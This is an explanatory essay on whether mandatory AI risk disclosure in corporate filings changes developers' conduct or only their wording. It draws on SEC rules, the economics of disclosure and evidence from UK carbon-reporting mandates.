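# Mandatory AI risk disclosure in corporate reports: does it change what developers do, or only what they say?

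## What companies must already say about AI risk

Mandatory AI risk disclosure legally requires companies to describe, in a public document, the dangers that artificial intelligence poses to their own business or to other people. A government can require this in the annual report, in the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, or in a separate safety report. A company can still build and release what it likes, as long as it describes the risks. It is therefore an open question whether the requirement leads developers to test their models for longer, restrict them or delay them, or only to write more about risk.

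Mandatory disclosure could plausibly change what AI developers do, or only what they say. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, make the hopeful case. Once companies publish their risks, investors can demand a higher return from careless companies and accept a lower one from careful ones, which gives managers a financial reason to take care. They point to a 2023 US rule on cyberattacks, after which companies "appear to be devoting more resources to the problem", although they offer no comparison with companies outside the rule. The sceptical case rests on how lawyers use disclosures. The law firm White & Case, in *Key considerations for updating 2025 annual report risk factors*, tells clients that well-drafted risk warnings can serve as "a form of free liability insurance". That protection gives a company a good reason to write warnings without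 giving it any reason to change its product.

Most of what the law requires companies to say about AI is narrative disclosure, meaning a description in words rather than a figure. This leaves room for boilerplate, which is text so general that most other companies could file it unchanged. A bank or a chipmaker could file the sentence "Our use of AI may expose us to legal and reputational harm." A developer can also be specific and still mislead. Safety-washing means statements that make a developer look more careful about AI risk than it is, such as a long account of a testing programme whose results never delay a launch. AI-washing means false or exaggerated claims about a company's use of AI or its abilities, usually aimed at investors or customers. A real effect is a change in what a company does, beyond what it reports, caused by a duty to disclose. The change may not be an improvement,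 since a company might respond by setting up a committee that does nothing useful.

### The filings and their readers

In the United States, the duty to report business risks comes mainly from securities law, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) administers. A company about to sell shares to the public files a registration statement (Form S-1). Once public, it files an annual report (Form 10-K), quarterly reports (Form 10-Q), and a Form 8-K within four business days of certain significant events.

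The intended readers of these filings are investors and the analysts who advise them. SEC staff also read them, though not every filing every year. Gerding (2024), then director of the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, wrote in *The State of Disclosure Review* that the division had over 400 staff, more than 70% of them working on disclosure review. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the staff to review each reporting company at least once every three years, and in fiscal year 2023 they reviewed about 3,300. When a disclosure looks thin, they write to the company, and they publish the letters and replies after the review. Lawyers for disappointed shareholders also read the filings. Strauss and colleagues report 7 US securities class actions over AI statements in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 12 in the part of 2025 they could count.

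The risk factors section of a filing matters most for AI. It is governed by Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rulebook for the parts of a filing outside the financial statements. Under the text in FindLaw's *§ 17.229.105 (Item 105) Risk factors*, a company must discuss the material factors that make its shares speculative or risky, give each risk its own descriptive heading, and explain concisely, in plain English, how the risk affects the company or its securities. If the discussion runs past 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages. Item 105 discourages companies from listing risks that could apply to any company. A company may still include them, but must put them at the end under "General Risk Factors".

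Item 105 does not require a company to explain what it is doing about a risk. A developer could comply fully by accurately describing a danger it has done nothing to reduce.

### Materiality

Most US disclosure rules cover only material facts. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *TSC Industries v. Northway*, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For events that may never happen, materiality depends on balancing the event's probability and its magnitude, under the court's later decision in *Basic v. Levinson*.

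Some AI risks are clearly material to investors. The D&O Diary, a blog on the liability of company directors and officers, describes a class action in which shareholders allege that Reddit downplayed the impact of Google's AI on Reddit's business. If a search engine's AI feature cuts a website's traffic, the site's advertising revenue falls too, and any investor would want to know.

A much graver harm may fail the materiality test. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion privately estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance that, this year, its model will help someone cause a disaster that kills 100,000 people and bankrupts the company. Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, so their expected loss is $50 million. That is 0.01% of the company's value, less than the shares move on an ordinary morning. The expected number of deaths is ten a year, but these count for an investor only to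 the extent that they lead to lawsuits, fines or lost customers. A court might still find the risk material, because *Basic* sets no numerical minimum, but the company's lawyers could argue in good faith that it is not.

Harm to outsiders sometimes becomes a financial risk to the company. In May 2025, as Strauss and colleagues recount, a US court allowed a suit against Character.AI and Google to proceed over a teenager's suicide, which a chatbot had allegedly encouraged. But the company's financial risk reflects the harm less well when the disaster is larger and less likely, because bankruptcy caps what the company can pay.

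Double materiality is a wider test that also counts a company's effects on people and the environment. The EU applies it to large companies through its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive. No EU reporting standard is devoted to AI, but a company covered by the directive should still report material harm that its AI does to workers or consumers, even if shareholders lose nothing. The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires all but small companies to describe their principal risks and uncertainties in a strategic report, and leaves directors to judge whether AI is one of them.

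### Builders and users, listed and private

Most companies that write about AI in their annual reports use it but don't build it. According to a count cited by White & Case, 72% of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, disclosed at least one material AI risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. Their warnings mostly concern new regulation, cybersecurity, wrong answers from AI systems, and rivals who use AI better. A retailer worried about a faulty chatbot can switch supplier or withdraw the product, but it has no say in how the supplier trained the underlying model or how long the tests lasted. Those decisions belong to the companies that build AI, above all frontier developers, which train the most capable models. The rise in disclosure is therefore weak evidence about the developers whose conduct matters most for severe risks.

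Some AI developers, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, are publicly traded and file a Form 10-K every year. Others have grown very large while private. When Strauss and colleagues wrote in October 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were both private, so they were subject to the SEC's anti-fraud rules but not its continuing disclosure requirements. Anthropic has since filed a Form S-1.

A company could once stay private only while it had few owners. Strauss and colleagues trace the change to the JOBS Act of 2012, which raised the threshold for compulsory registration from 500 shareholders of record to 2,000, or 500 who are not accredited investors (people with high incomes or wealth). Employees who received their shares as pay do not count. A special purpose vehicle, a company that pools many investors' money for one investment, counts as a single shareholder. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised more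 than $50 billion of venture capital in 2025 under these rules. Strauss and colleagues want Congress to reverse the changes, so that size alone would again require a developer to report publicly. State and EU laws already require separate safety documents from frontier developers, whether or not they are listed.

Risks at private AI developers can still appear in the public filings of companies that invest in them. Amazon has a stake in Anthropic and Microsoft has one in OpenAI, so each must consider whether trouble at the developer would be material to its own shareholders. Because that depends on how much the stake is worth, the investor's annual report is unlikely to include the developer's test results.

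### The federal position

SEC staff apply the general disclosure rules to AI. In his June 2024 statement, Gerding wrote that several existing rules "may require disclosure" about a company's use of AI and the risks of that use. This disclosure could belong in the description of the business, the risk factors, management's discussion of results, the financial statements or the account of the board's role in overseeing risk. Staff would consider whether a company defined what it meant by AI, tailored its disclosure instead of using boilerplate, wrote about its own use of the technology rather than "generic buzz", and had a reasonable basis for its claims. Gerding added that the statement had no legal force.

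The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which Congress created in the Dodd-Frank Act to advise the agency, wanted more. On 4 December 2025 it adopted a recommendation on AI by 14 votes to 2, with two abstentions, according to the SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025). The fullest summary is Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The committee asked the SEC to have companies do the following:

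- define what they mean by "artificial intelligence", either in their own words or with an existing official definition;
- disclose how the board oversees the deployment of AI, if it does;
- report separately, where material, how AI affects their internal operations and their dealings with consumers.

Internal effects would include job cuts and retraining, and consumer effects would include an airline's use of AI to set prices. The committee proposed fitting the disclosures into existing items of Regulation S-K and giving companies up to a year to prepare.

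The committee's main reason was that investors could not compare one company with another. It called current disclosures "uneven and inconsistent" and cited figures showing that 60% of S&P 500 companies regarded AI as a material risk, 40% provided AI-related disclosures, and 15% described board oversight of AI. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 72% in White & Case's memo, and with each other, since a company that considers a risk material should disclose it. The counts probably cover different years and use different definitions of an AI disclosure. That lends some support to the committee's complaint that nobody has settled what companies should report.

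Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 Form 8-K filings on AI that 1,741 companies made between November 2022 and September 2025. Almost all concerned commercial matters such as licensing deals, computing contracts and financial results, which suggests that companies consider AI important enough to announce when the news is good.

Before the committee voted, SEC Chairman Paul Atkins argued in *Remarks At The Investor Advisory Committee Meeting* (Atkins, 2025) that existing rules already require companies to report AI's effects on their results, risks and business model whenever those effects are material. Because those rules depend on materiality, they need no rewriting each time a technology appears, and he urged the agency to resist prescriptive requirements for every "new thing". In *Iceboxes And Soapboxes* (Peirce, 2025), Commissioner Hester Peirce asked why uneven disclosure was a problem,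 since a newly public company with a handful of employees uses AI differently from a global one with thousands. She thought companies were better placed than the SEC to define AI. She also noted that the committee had attached a materiality condition only to its request about AI's effects, and argued that the SEC has no authority to compel immaterial disclosure unless Congress directs it to.

The commissioners disagreed about the recommendation. *Remarks at the Meeting of the Investor Advisory Committee* (Crenshaw, 2025) called it "very helpful". The D&O Diary criticized it as too modest because it covered the effects of deploying AI but did not expressly cover the risks, and left out AI that competitors, customers or suppliers deploy.

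Peirce has a fair point about comparability, since two filings may differ because the companies do. Atkins's confidence is harder to share, because a rule that covers AI in principle can still produce boilerplate, and Strauss and colleagues found that SEC staff repeatedly wrote to companies for more detail. Another of Peirce's objections matters most for anyone who hopes disclosure will make AI safer. She warned that a duty to disclose board oversight "could nudge companies to set up a superfluous AI oversight function", and held that SEC disclosure rules should not be used to shape corporate behaviour, which is what people hoping for safer AI want them to do. She assumes that disclosure can have real effects, but considers them a drawback.

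The agency's leaders have since kept to that position. Jones Day's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Atkins and the director of corporation finance criticised mandates that press companies into particular governance practices as "regulation by shaming", and called for a rethink of overlong risk factors. In March, Atkins again rejected "disclosure checklists" for AI, according to Goodwin's *SEC Chairman Atkins on AI* (2026). But the SEC still enforces its existing disclosure rules. *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures* (Prentice, 2026) reports that the SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, said in October 2026 that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures. Worries about a possible investment bubble and circular deals between AI companies prompted the scrutiny.

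The AUDIT AI Act, the bill that would most directly change the SEC's rules, is also mainly about money. Two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced it on 19 November 2026. It would give the SEC 180 days to write rules on AI spending, financing and risk, according to *Four Senators Want Public Companies to Show Investors the Debt and Deals* (Faisal, 2026). *US senators seek greater disclosure of AI financing risks* (IANS, 2026) adds that the rules would cover corporate oversight. The bill's most detailed requirements concern the joint ventures, leases and guarantees through which companies pay for data centres. If Congress passed the bill, Peirce's point about authority would be much weaker, at least for the matters the act names.

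Two other proposals address AI companies more directly. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported in September on a Senate measure that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, would enforce instead of the SEC. In the House, a bipartisan group introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act in March 2026. It would require developers of certain large models to publish how they train, evaluate and monitor them, and what the models' limits and risks are. The law firm Alston & Bird describes the bill's purpose as providing transparency to the public without regulating AI itself.

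## Deciding whose conduct should change and who will press for it

Of the bills before Congress, the AUDIT AI Act would inform investors and the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would inform the public. The choice of reader matters because a company usually changes its conduct only if somebody reads the disclosure and then does something the company cares about.

Someone designing a rule should start with the specific conduct it is meant to change, such as whether frontier developers test a model's ability to help make biological weapons before they release it. "AI companies should be more careful" is too vague because it doesn't specify which companies or which decision. The designer can then ask who would notice a skipped test and what they could do about it. The people in danger often can't do much. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) separates the "AI subjects" who bear the harm from the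 "AI actors" who can prevent it. The paper draws on 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and compares incidents with the risk factors in SEC filings.

### The routes from a statement to a decision

Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, call the usual sequence in a disclosure system an action cycle. A government sets up the system, companies publish new information, and readers weigh it and change what they do. The companies then notice the readers' reaction, weigh it and respond. The cycle can break at any step, and readers and companies can also respond in ways that don't serve the purpose of the disclosure. A shopper who uses a nutrition label to pick biscuits with fewer calories but more saturated fat has changed her behaviour without reducing her risk of heart disease, which the label was meant to do. A developer could likewise respond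 to public interest in one safety test by training its model to pass that test.

Investors can charge a careless developer more for new money, as Strauss and colleagues hope, but only if the developer needs their money and the disclosure contains new information about a danger large enough to affect profits. Frontier developers need the money, but it is less clear that investors care about the dangers. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) tested whether investors demand a higher return for exposure to news about four kinds of AI risk. They consistently did so only for misinformation, and the paper links that result to uncertainty about government policy, so investors may have been worrying about new laws. The study covers news and the stock market as a whole, so a frank filing from a single developer might still move that developer's share price.

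Customers can switch to a better developer only if one exists and they can recognize it. A business that has built its software around one developer's model will find switching expensive, and it has more reason to care about wrong answers and leaked data than about harm to strangers. Even people whose own lives are at stake may ignore a disclosure. Fung and colleagues describe how US states required hospitals to disclose medical errors after the Institute of Medicine estimated that such errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year. Most patients ignored hospital report cards and relied on their doctors, friends and families. Hospitals also had trouble separating errors from bad luck, and few people were present when a mistake happened. Similar difficulties arise with AI developers, because outsiders rarely see the tests and may disagree about whether a harmful answer counts as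 a safety failure.

Staff are better placed to press for change. They understand the technical text, and rival developers want to hire them, so they can leave. But they often know more than their employer publishes, so a disclosure helps them mainly by giving them a public promise to hold the company to. Departures can also backfire if the most careful people leave first.

Developers also read their rivals' reports. An engineer may find that a competitor runs a test her own company doesn't, and a director may ask why. Comparison works best when companies report the same information in the same format, which a government can require. It can also lower standards, since a developer that tests for four weeks may cut back after learning that its rivals test for two.

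Managers may learn something from gathering the data, even if no outsider reads the result. A company that must publish its number of serious incidents has to count them, and the chief executive may never have seen the total before. Fung and colleagues note that safety officers can use a disclosure duty to win support for improvements they have long wanted. Companies sometimes act before any reader could respond. Food companies, for example, introduced healthier products well before nutrition labels became compulsory. For disclosure to affect an AI developer in this way, the duty must require facts that someone has to collect, rather than statements like "our models may be misused", which a lawyer can write without speaking to an engineer.

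But a duty to publish findings can also discourage a company from looking for them. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the economics of disclosure, gives the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose the results. An AI developer might skip a test of dangerous capabilities for the same reason. A rule that requires developers to publish test results should therefore also require them to run the tests, or at least to list the ones they did not run.

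To use a disclosure against the company that wrote it, plaintiffs and regulators need a statement specific enough to be false, a way to find out that it is false, and the legal power to act. Shareholders can sue over a misleading filing, but securities law does little for bystanders injured by the product.

US mortgage lending shows how much a regulator can add to the pressure that disclosure creates. Since 1975 the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act has required banks to report their lending, and the data now cover borrowers' race, gender and income. Advocacy groups used the figures to press individual banks to lend more to minorities and in inner cities. Regulators also considered the figures when deciding whether to approve a bank's merger, and Fung and colleagues report research finding that banks tended to improve their lending before applying. A government department would have similar power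 over an AI developer if it studied the developer's safety report before awarding it a contract.

### Why silence might count as bad news

One argument suggests that most of this is unnecessary, because companies will disclose without a mandate. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates it with a box of apples. Buyers can see that the box holds at most 100 apples, and the seller may stay silent but may not lie. If he says nothing, buyers should assume the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", they should assume exactly six, because with seven he could have said "at least seven" and charged more. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number.

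With several sellers, the process is called unravelling. Suppose three AI developers have safety scores of 9, 6 and 3, and customers who hear nothing assume the average, 6. The developer with 9 publishes its score. Customers now expect 4.5 from the two that remain silent, so the developer with 6 publishes too, and customers can infer that the last one scored 3. A law against lying is therefore enough to reveal all three scores without a disclosure law.

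Milgrom (1981) proved a general version in *Good News and Bad News*. A salesman has several pieces of data about his product and can conceal any of them but not misreport them. The buyer assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman reveals everything relevant to the purchase.

The proof assumes the buyer knows when the salesman is withholding something, so in effect the buyer can verify the claim "I have reported everything I know." Nobody outside an AI developer can verify that claim today. If a developer ran 50 tests and published 40, a reader who doesn't know about the other ten can't infer anything from their omission.

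Milgrom also showed that when the buyer can absorb only some of the data, the salesman reports the most favourable items, as many as the buyer can take in. The buyer remains sceptical about the rest but never learns what they are. A very long safety report carries the same risk, because most readers may get through only its summary.

Grossman's argument also requires claims that somebody can check. A jeweller can confirm the weight a diamond seller states, but nobody can verify a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world" or a developer's claim that its safety testing is industry-leading. Grossman's remedy for such cases is a warranty. A carmaker can't easily prove that it builds cars well, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down, and refusing to promise would make buyers suspicious. An AI developer could offer a warranty against faulty software, but not a credible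 one against a disaster that would bankrupt it.

Dranove and Jin list further assumptions, several of which fit AI developers badly:

- Sellers know the quality of their own product, whereas developers sometimes discover what a model can do only after releasing it.
- Quality has a single dimension, whereas a model may be safe against one kind of misuse and dangerous in another. If a law requires disclosure on only one dimension, companies may improve that one and neglect the others.
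- Disclosure costs nothing, whereas a detailed account of a model's weaknesses could help rivals or criminals.
- Buyers will pay for any improvement in quality.

The last assumption is the most problematic here. A customer may correctly infer from a developer's silence that its model could help a stranger attack a power grid, and still buy the model because it is cheap and does the customer's work well. Scepticism doesn't help unless the reader also cares about the harm. A whole industry may also prefer silence. Dranove and Jin cite cigarette makers, who were reluctant to disclose the long-term harm of smoking even if their own brand was less harmful than others, because the news could reduce demand for all cigarettes.

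These failures give a government a reason to intervene, though not in every case. If companies stay silent only because disclosure is expensive, forcing them to disclose can leave society worse off.

### When talk costs nothing

Much of the text in a filing consists of statements that a company can make freely and nobody can check. Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed this kind of communication in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In their model, a sender who knows more than the receiver chooses a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The sender reports only a range that contains the truth. Under some further assumptions, the message can be more informative when the two sides have more similar interests.

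Suppose a model's danger score can be anything from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and readers know that the developer wants them to believe a score 10 points below the truth. If the developer could report any number, it would subtract 10 points and readers would add them back, so exact numbers mean nothing. The developer can still convey some information by using only two words, "low" for scores under 70 and "high" for the rest. Readers who hear "low" assume the middle of that band, 35, and those who hear "high" assume 85. A developer whose true score is 70 wants readers to believe 60, which is 25 points from either assumption, so it has no reason to prefer one word. It prefers "low" when the score is below 70 and "high" when it is above, so it uses both words truthfully, though they give readers only a rough idea of the score.

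If the developer instead wants readers to believe a score 25 points below the truth, the "low" band covers the whole scale. Every developer then calls its model low-risk, so readers learn nothing. Boilerplate about AI risk may result as much from this conflict of interest as from lazy drafting, and telling companies to write more clearly would not remove the conflict.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, by Kartik, contrasts two kinds of model. In Grossman's and Milgrom's, people can withhold information but can't lie, while in Crawford and Sobel's they can say anything without penalty. Kartik studies situations in between, where people can lie but face a penalty for it. Corporate filings fall into this middle group. A developer that invents a test result risks a fraud case, but one that writes "we are committed to responsible development" risks very little. A rule can bring disclosures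 closer to Grossman's and Milgrom's models by requiring factual claims that an outsider could disprove, provided the penalty for false statements is large enough.

### Whether mandates usually work

Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, think mandated disclosure is a mistake. They found several hundred disclosure statutes in three states (California, Michigan and Illinois), and their survey of the evidence found that such mandates generally fail to inform people or improve their decisions. In their view, failure is built in because lawmakers must choose the right information, companies must assemble and present it properly, and readers must find, understand and use it, and these rarely all happen. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

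They mainly criticize the standard forms that companies give ordinary people facing unfamiliar choices, such as a mortgage or an operation. Their argument that disclosure overwhelms readers applies less to analysts, regulators and rival engineers, who read AI disclosures for a living, than to a developer's customers. Their objection that disclosure mandates drive out better regulation applies in full, because a legislature that has made AI developers publish safety reports may well feel that it has dealt with AI safety.

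The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* replies that Ben-Shahar and Schneider ignore many cases in which disclosure seems to work. Fung, Graham and Weil are sympathetic to disclosure, but after examining eighteen policies in *Full Disclosure* (2007), they concluded that such policies are often ineffective or counterproductive. In the earlier study of eight US systems, Fung and colleagues had rated corporate financial reporting, mortgage-lending data and Los Angeles restaurant hygiene grades as highly effective.

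The restaurant grades are a reason for caution about such ratings. In the late 1990s Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display an A, B or C in the window, and Jin and Leslie reported in 2003 that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20%. Both camps accepted the case, and Ho's *Fudging the Nudge* points out that even Ben-Shahar and Schneider treated it as an exception. But the result did not hold up when Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) used better data and methods in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They noted that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California. Jin and Leslie (2019), replying under the same title, stood by their conclusion but acknowledged that the fall was clear only in comparison with central and northern California, and statistically insignificant in comparison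 with the rest of Southern California. A fading regional outbreak would produce that pattern, although this doesn't rule out some effect from the grades.

A hygiene grade in a restaurant window is about as easy to use as a disclosure can be. Diners see it when choosing where to eat, care about the result, and can usually go to another restaurant nearby. If researchers still dispute whether these grades reduced illness, anyone proposing to require long safety reports about unlikely disasters needs a much stronger case for who will act on them.

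### An invented example: the $200 million safety measure

Suppose an AI developer can buy a safety measure for $200 million. The measure cuts by one percentage point the chance of an incident that would cost the company $10 billion and everyone else $90 billion. These figures are invented.

The measure costs $200 million but is worth only $100 million to the company (1% of $10 billion), so the company declines. Its total value to everyone, including the company, is $1 billion (1% of $100 billion), five times its cost.

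Now a law requires the company to disclose whether it has taken the measure. If it has not, and readers notice and act, the company loses a further $150 million through lost customers, departing staff or trouble with regulators. The company compares the cost of the measure with its expected loss from skipping it, which is $100 million plus the chance of a reaction times $150 million.

| Chance that readers notice and act | Expected loss without the measure | Decision |
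|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 million | Declines |
| 50% | $175 million | Declines |
| 80% | $220 million | Adopts |
| 100% | $250 million | Adopts |

The company's decision changes when the chance of detection reaches two in three. Below that, the law produces an accurate statement but has no real effect. If the measure cost $300 million, the company would decline it even if detection were certain, although its value to society would still be more than three times its cost.

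Who reads the disclosure matters more than how many people read it. An investor who owns shares only in this company would do the same sum and approve of skipping the measure, because it would cost shareholders $200 million and save them $100 million. With better disclosure, that investor can correct a manager who neglects the company's own $10 billion risk, but neither of them gains a reason to count the other $90 billion. The extra $150 million has to come mostly from people who do count it, such as regulators, worried staff or customers with a conscience. Investors who also own shares in the businesses that the incident would damage might count part of it. A designer who wants to protect outsiders therefore can't rely on a document written for shareholders.

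### Competition between developers

The example leaves out rivals, who make the company's choice harder. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) explains that an advanced model costs a great deal to develop and relatively little to supply to each additional user. A developer has a strong incentive to test less thoroughly if doing so lets it take the lead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into three parts: impatience for the gains, harm that falls on others, and competition with rivals. Disclosure to investors does little about the harm to others and may do nothing about the competition.

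Suppose the safety measure also delays the company's next model, and the company would lose $100 million of business to a rival during the delay. That brings the measure's total cost to $300 million, more than the $250 million the company would lose if readers reacted, so it would skip the measure even if a reaction were certain. If the rival must make the same disclosure and adopts the measure too, neither takes business from the other, and the cost falls back to $200 million. At an 80% chance of a reaction, both adopt it. This is a strong reason to cover every close competitor, private or listed, because under a duty that applies only to listed companies, a careful one could lose business to private rivals that face no such pressure.

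Disclosure might also help developers to slow down together. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", meaning slower development of AI capabilities while safety research catches up, and the heads of several rival companies soon voiced support. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that each choose a speed between a complete pause and a flat-out race. The companies can sustain a slower pace more easily if they give some weight to the losses they would cause to society. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reviews earlier models and notes that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. A company that can't see its rival's progress has good reason to fear that the rival is cheating, and credible reports could reduce that fear.

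But a company can also learn from a rival's report that it is losing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players' positions in a simplified race, and their opponents' behaviour, influenced how often they made unsafe choices. The finding is only suggestive, because it came from exploratory analysis and the experiment did not test transparency. Still, it gives those designing disclosure rules some reason to treat facts about safety work differently from facts about capabilities. A developer that learns a rival has spent three months on testing can do the same with less risk of falling behind, but one that learns the rival's unreleased model is far ahead may skip the tests.

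## Asking for figures: what emissions and mine-safety reporting changed

A developer can match a rival's three months of testing only if both companies mean the same thing by a month of testing. A law can ensure this by requiring a figure with a fixed definition instead of a description. No such law for AI is old enough to study, but several countries have required figures on greenhouse gases or mine safety, and economists have tried to measure how companies responded. Many found that emissions or safety problems fell by around a tenth. That would be a substantial effect for a rule that only requires companies to publish something, although some of the estimates are less reliable than they appear.

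### How difference-in-differences works

European companies were already cutting their emissions in the 2010s, so a fall after a new law may have nothing to do with the law. Most researchers therefore use difference-in-differences, which compares the change among companies under a new rule with the change among similar companies outside it. These numbers are invented:

| | Emissions before the law | Emissions after the law |
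|---|---|---|
| Companies the law covers | 100 | 80 |
| Similar companies it doesn't cover | 100 | 88 |

The covered companies cut 20 units, but they would probably have cut about 12 without the law, as the other companies did. The law's estimated effect is the remaining 8.

The subtraction removes whatever affected both groups equally, such as a fall in the price of natural gas, but not what affected only the covered companies. If their government also taxed coal that year, part of the 8 is due to the tax. Researchers usually check that the two groups moved in parallel before the law. This makes the result more believable, but it can't prove that the groups would have stayed parallel without the law.

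With many companies and years, researchers fit an equation, which in simplified form is:

ln(emissions) = the company's usual level + the effect of the year + b × (1 if the company is covered and the law is in force, otherwise 0) + other factors

The equation uses the natural logarithm of emissions, so an estimate of b = −0.082 means that emissions fell by 1 − e^(−0.082), or about 8%.

### Greenhouse gases in British annual reports

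Since October 2013 the UK has required its listed companies to state their greenhouse gas emissions in the annual report. They report direct emissions from their own sites and vehicles (Scope 1) and emissions from generating the energy they buy (Scope 2). Both are given in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that weights six kinds of gas by how much each warms the planet. Companies must also report the total relative to some measure of their activity, such as sales.

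In *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, Jouvenot and Krueger (2019) show how mandatory reporting changed what companies disclosed by comparing the reports of Unilever and Tesco. In 2012, one company reported its total reduction since 2008 and the other reported yearly percentage cuts, so an investor couldn't tell which emitted less. A year later, both reported their emissions in tonnes, along with a ratio. By the end of 2016, about 98% of the companies required to report their emissions were doing so, compared with 40% of listed companies elsewhere in Europe.

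The best data on emissions come from a separate law, the EU's emissions trading system, which makes large industrial sites buy or hold permits for what they emit. Accredited outsiders therefore verify each site's figure, and a public register has listed the figures since well before 2013. This lets researchers measure British companies' emissions in the same way before and after the reporting duty began.

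One team has used this register in three versions of a paper, and its estimate has shrunk each time. In *Fighting Climate Change with Disclosure?*, Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2019) found that the disclosure duty cut emissions by about 18%. *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance* gave a range of 14% to 18% in 2020, and about 8% in the 2021 journal version.

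The published paper doesn't explain the fall, but a comparison with the 2019 draft suggests some reasons. The draft covered 533 sites from 2008 to 2016 and compared listed British companies with two groups: unlisted British companies and listed companies elsewhere in the EU. The published version covers 729 sites from 2009 to 2018 and drops the unlisted companies, which may have lowered the estimate. When the draft used only the foreign listed companies for comparison, companies reporting for the first time still showed a cut of about 16%, but those that had been reporting voluntarily showed no clear effect. Voluntary reporters make up more than two-thirds of the British companies in the published sample, so one would expect a smaller average.

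The draft also described the cut as permanent, but in the published version British companies stay below the others for two years and then the gap closes. Adding 2017 and 2018 would therefore reduce the average cut. The extra years can't fully explain the difference between the versions, because the gap starts to close in years that both cover. The team also changed how it adjusted for differences between countries and industries, and outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed.

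The 8% estimate depends on judgements about which sites and years to include, as a footnote in the published paper shows. It leaves out sites that closed, even temporarily, on the ground that a closure probably had nothing to do with reporting. If closures count as a response to the duty, the estimated cut can reach about 26%. If they don't, and the comparison starts closer to 2013, it can be as low as about 5%. Only 24 of the 127 companies in the sample were under the duty, and all 24 were British. Anything else that happened to large British manufacturers in 2013 could therefore have produced the same result, as Downar and colleagues acknowledge.

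Jouvenot and Krueger studied more companies, 163 British and 356 from the rest of Europe, and found a larger cut in emissions of about 16%. An earlier full text of their paper put the total cut at 14.8%, with direct emissions down 7.7% and emissions from purchased energy down 18.9%. The fall in direct emissions is very close to the 8% that Downar and colleagues found with verified data.

The second figure may overstate the effect of the reporting duty. In 2013 the UK also introduced an extra carbon charge on its power stations, and Downar and colleagues point out that cleaner electricity lowers the Scope 2 emissions of everyone who buys it. A British supermarket could have reported a large cut without changing anything it did. The 8% figure is a safer estimate of the duty's effect, which may have lasted only a couple of years.

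### Why companies cut, and what it cost them

The earlier text by Jouvenot and Krueger also tested who was putting pressure on the companies. After the reporting duty began, institutional investors such as pension funds reduced their holdings in high-emitting British companies relative to low-emitting ones, and press controversies about the high emitters' emissions increased. When the first reports came out, share prices rose for companies that emitted less than their industry peers and fell for those that emitted more. None of this happened in the rest of Europe. These results are better evidence of investor pressure than anything yet available for AI, where investors seemed to demand a higher return only for misinformation risk.

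Emissions also became more alike within each industry, which Jouvenot and Krueger take as a sign that managers learned where they stood and caught up. The highest-emitting third of British companies cut their emissions by about 19% compared with similar companies abroad. Less encouragingly, the lowest-emitting third may have increased theirs. That increase is only borderline significant, and sorting companies by emissions each year makes such comparisons less reliable, but it is consistent with cleaner companies making less effort after learning how far ahead they were.

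The researchers disagree about cost. Jouvenot and Krueger conclude that companies made costly changes to their operations. Downar and colleagues reported in 2020 that production costs rose by 9%, almost matched by higher sales, but in the published version neither change is statistically significant. They suggest that companies found cheap ways to cut emissions. If that is right, the British evidence shows that publishing a figure can prompt a company to make easy changes it had neglected. It is weak evidence of whether a company would do something expensive, such as holding back a product for three months while a competitor launches.

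### Cuts that only move the emissions

A company can lower its reported emissions without lowering total emissions. It can shut its own generator and buy electricity, which moves emissions from Scope 1 to Scope 2, or pay a supplier to do the polluting work, which moves them to Scope 3, the emissions from the rest of its supply chain. The British duty doesn't cover Scope 3. Jouvenot and Krueger found no significant change in Scope 3 emissions, so their results show no sign that companies shifted a lot of emissions to suppliers, or that they cut emissions they didn't have to report.

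Downar and colleagues also can't detect every way a company might shift its emissions elsewhere instead of cutting them. Their data cover only Europe, so a company could have moved production to Asia without their detecting it. They also exclude any site that changed owners, so they would miss a listed company that sold its dirtiest plant to a private buyer.

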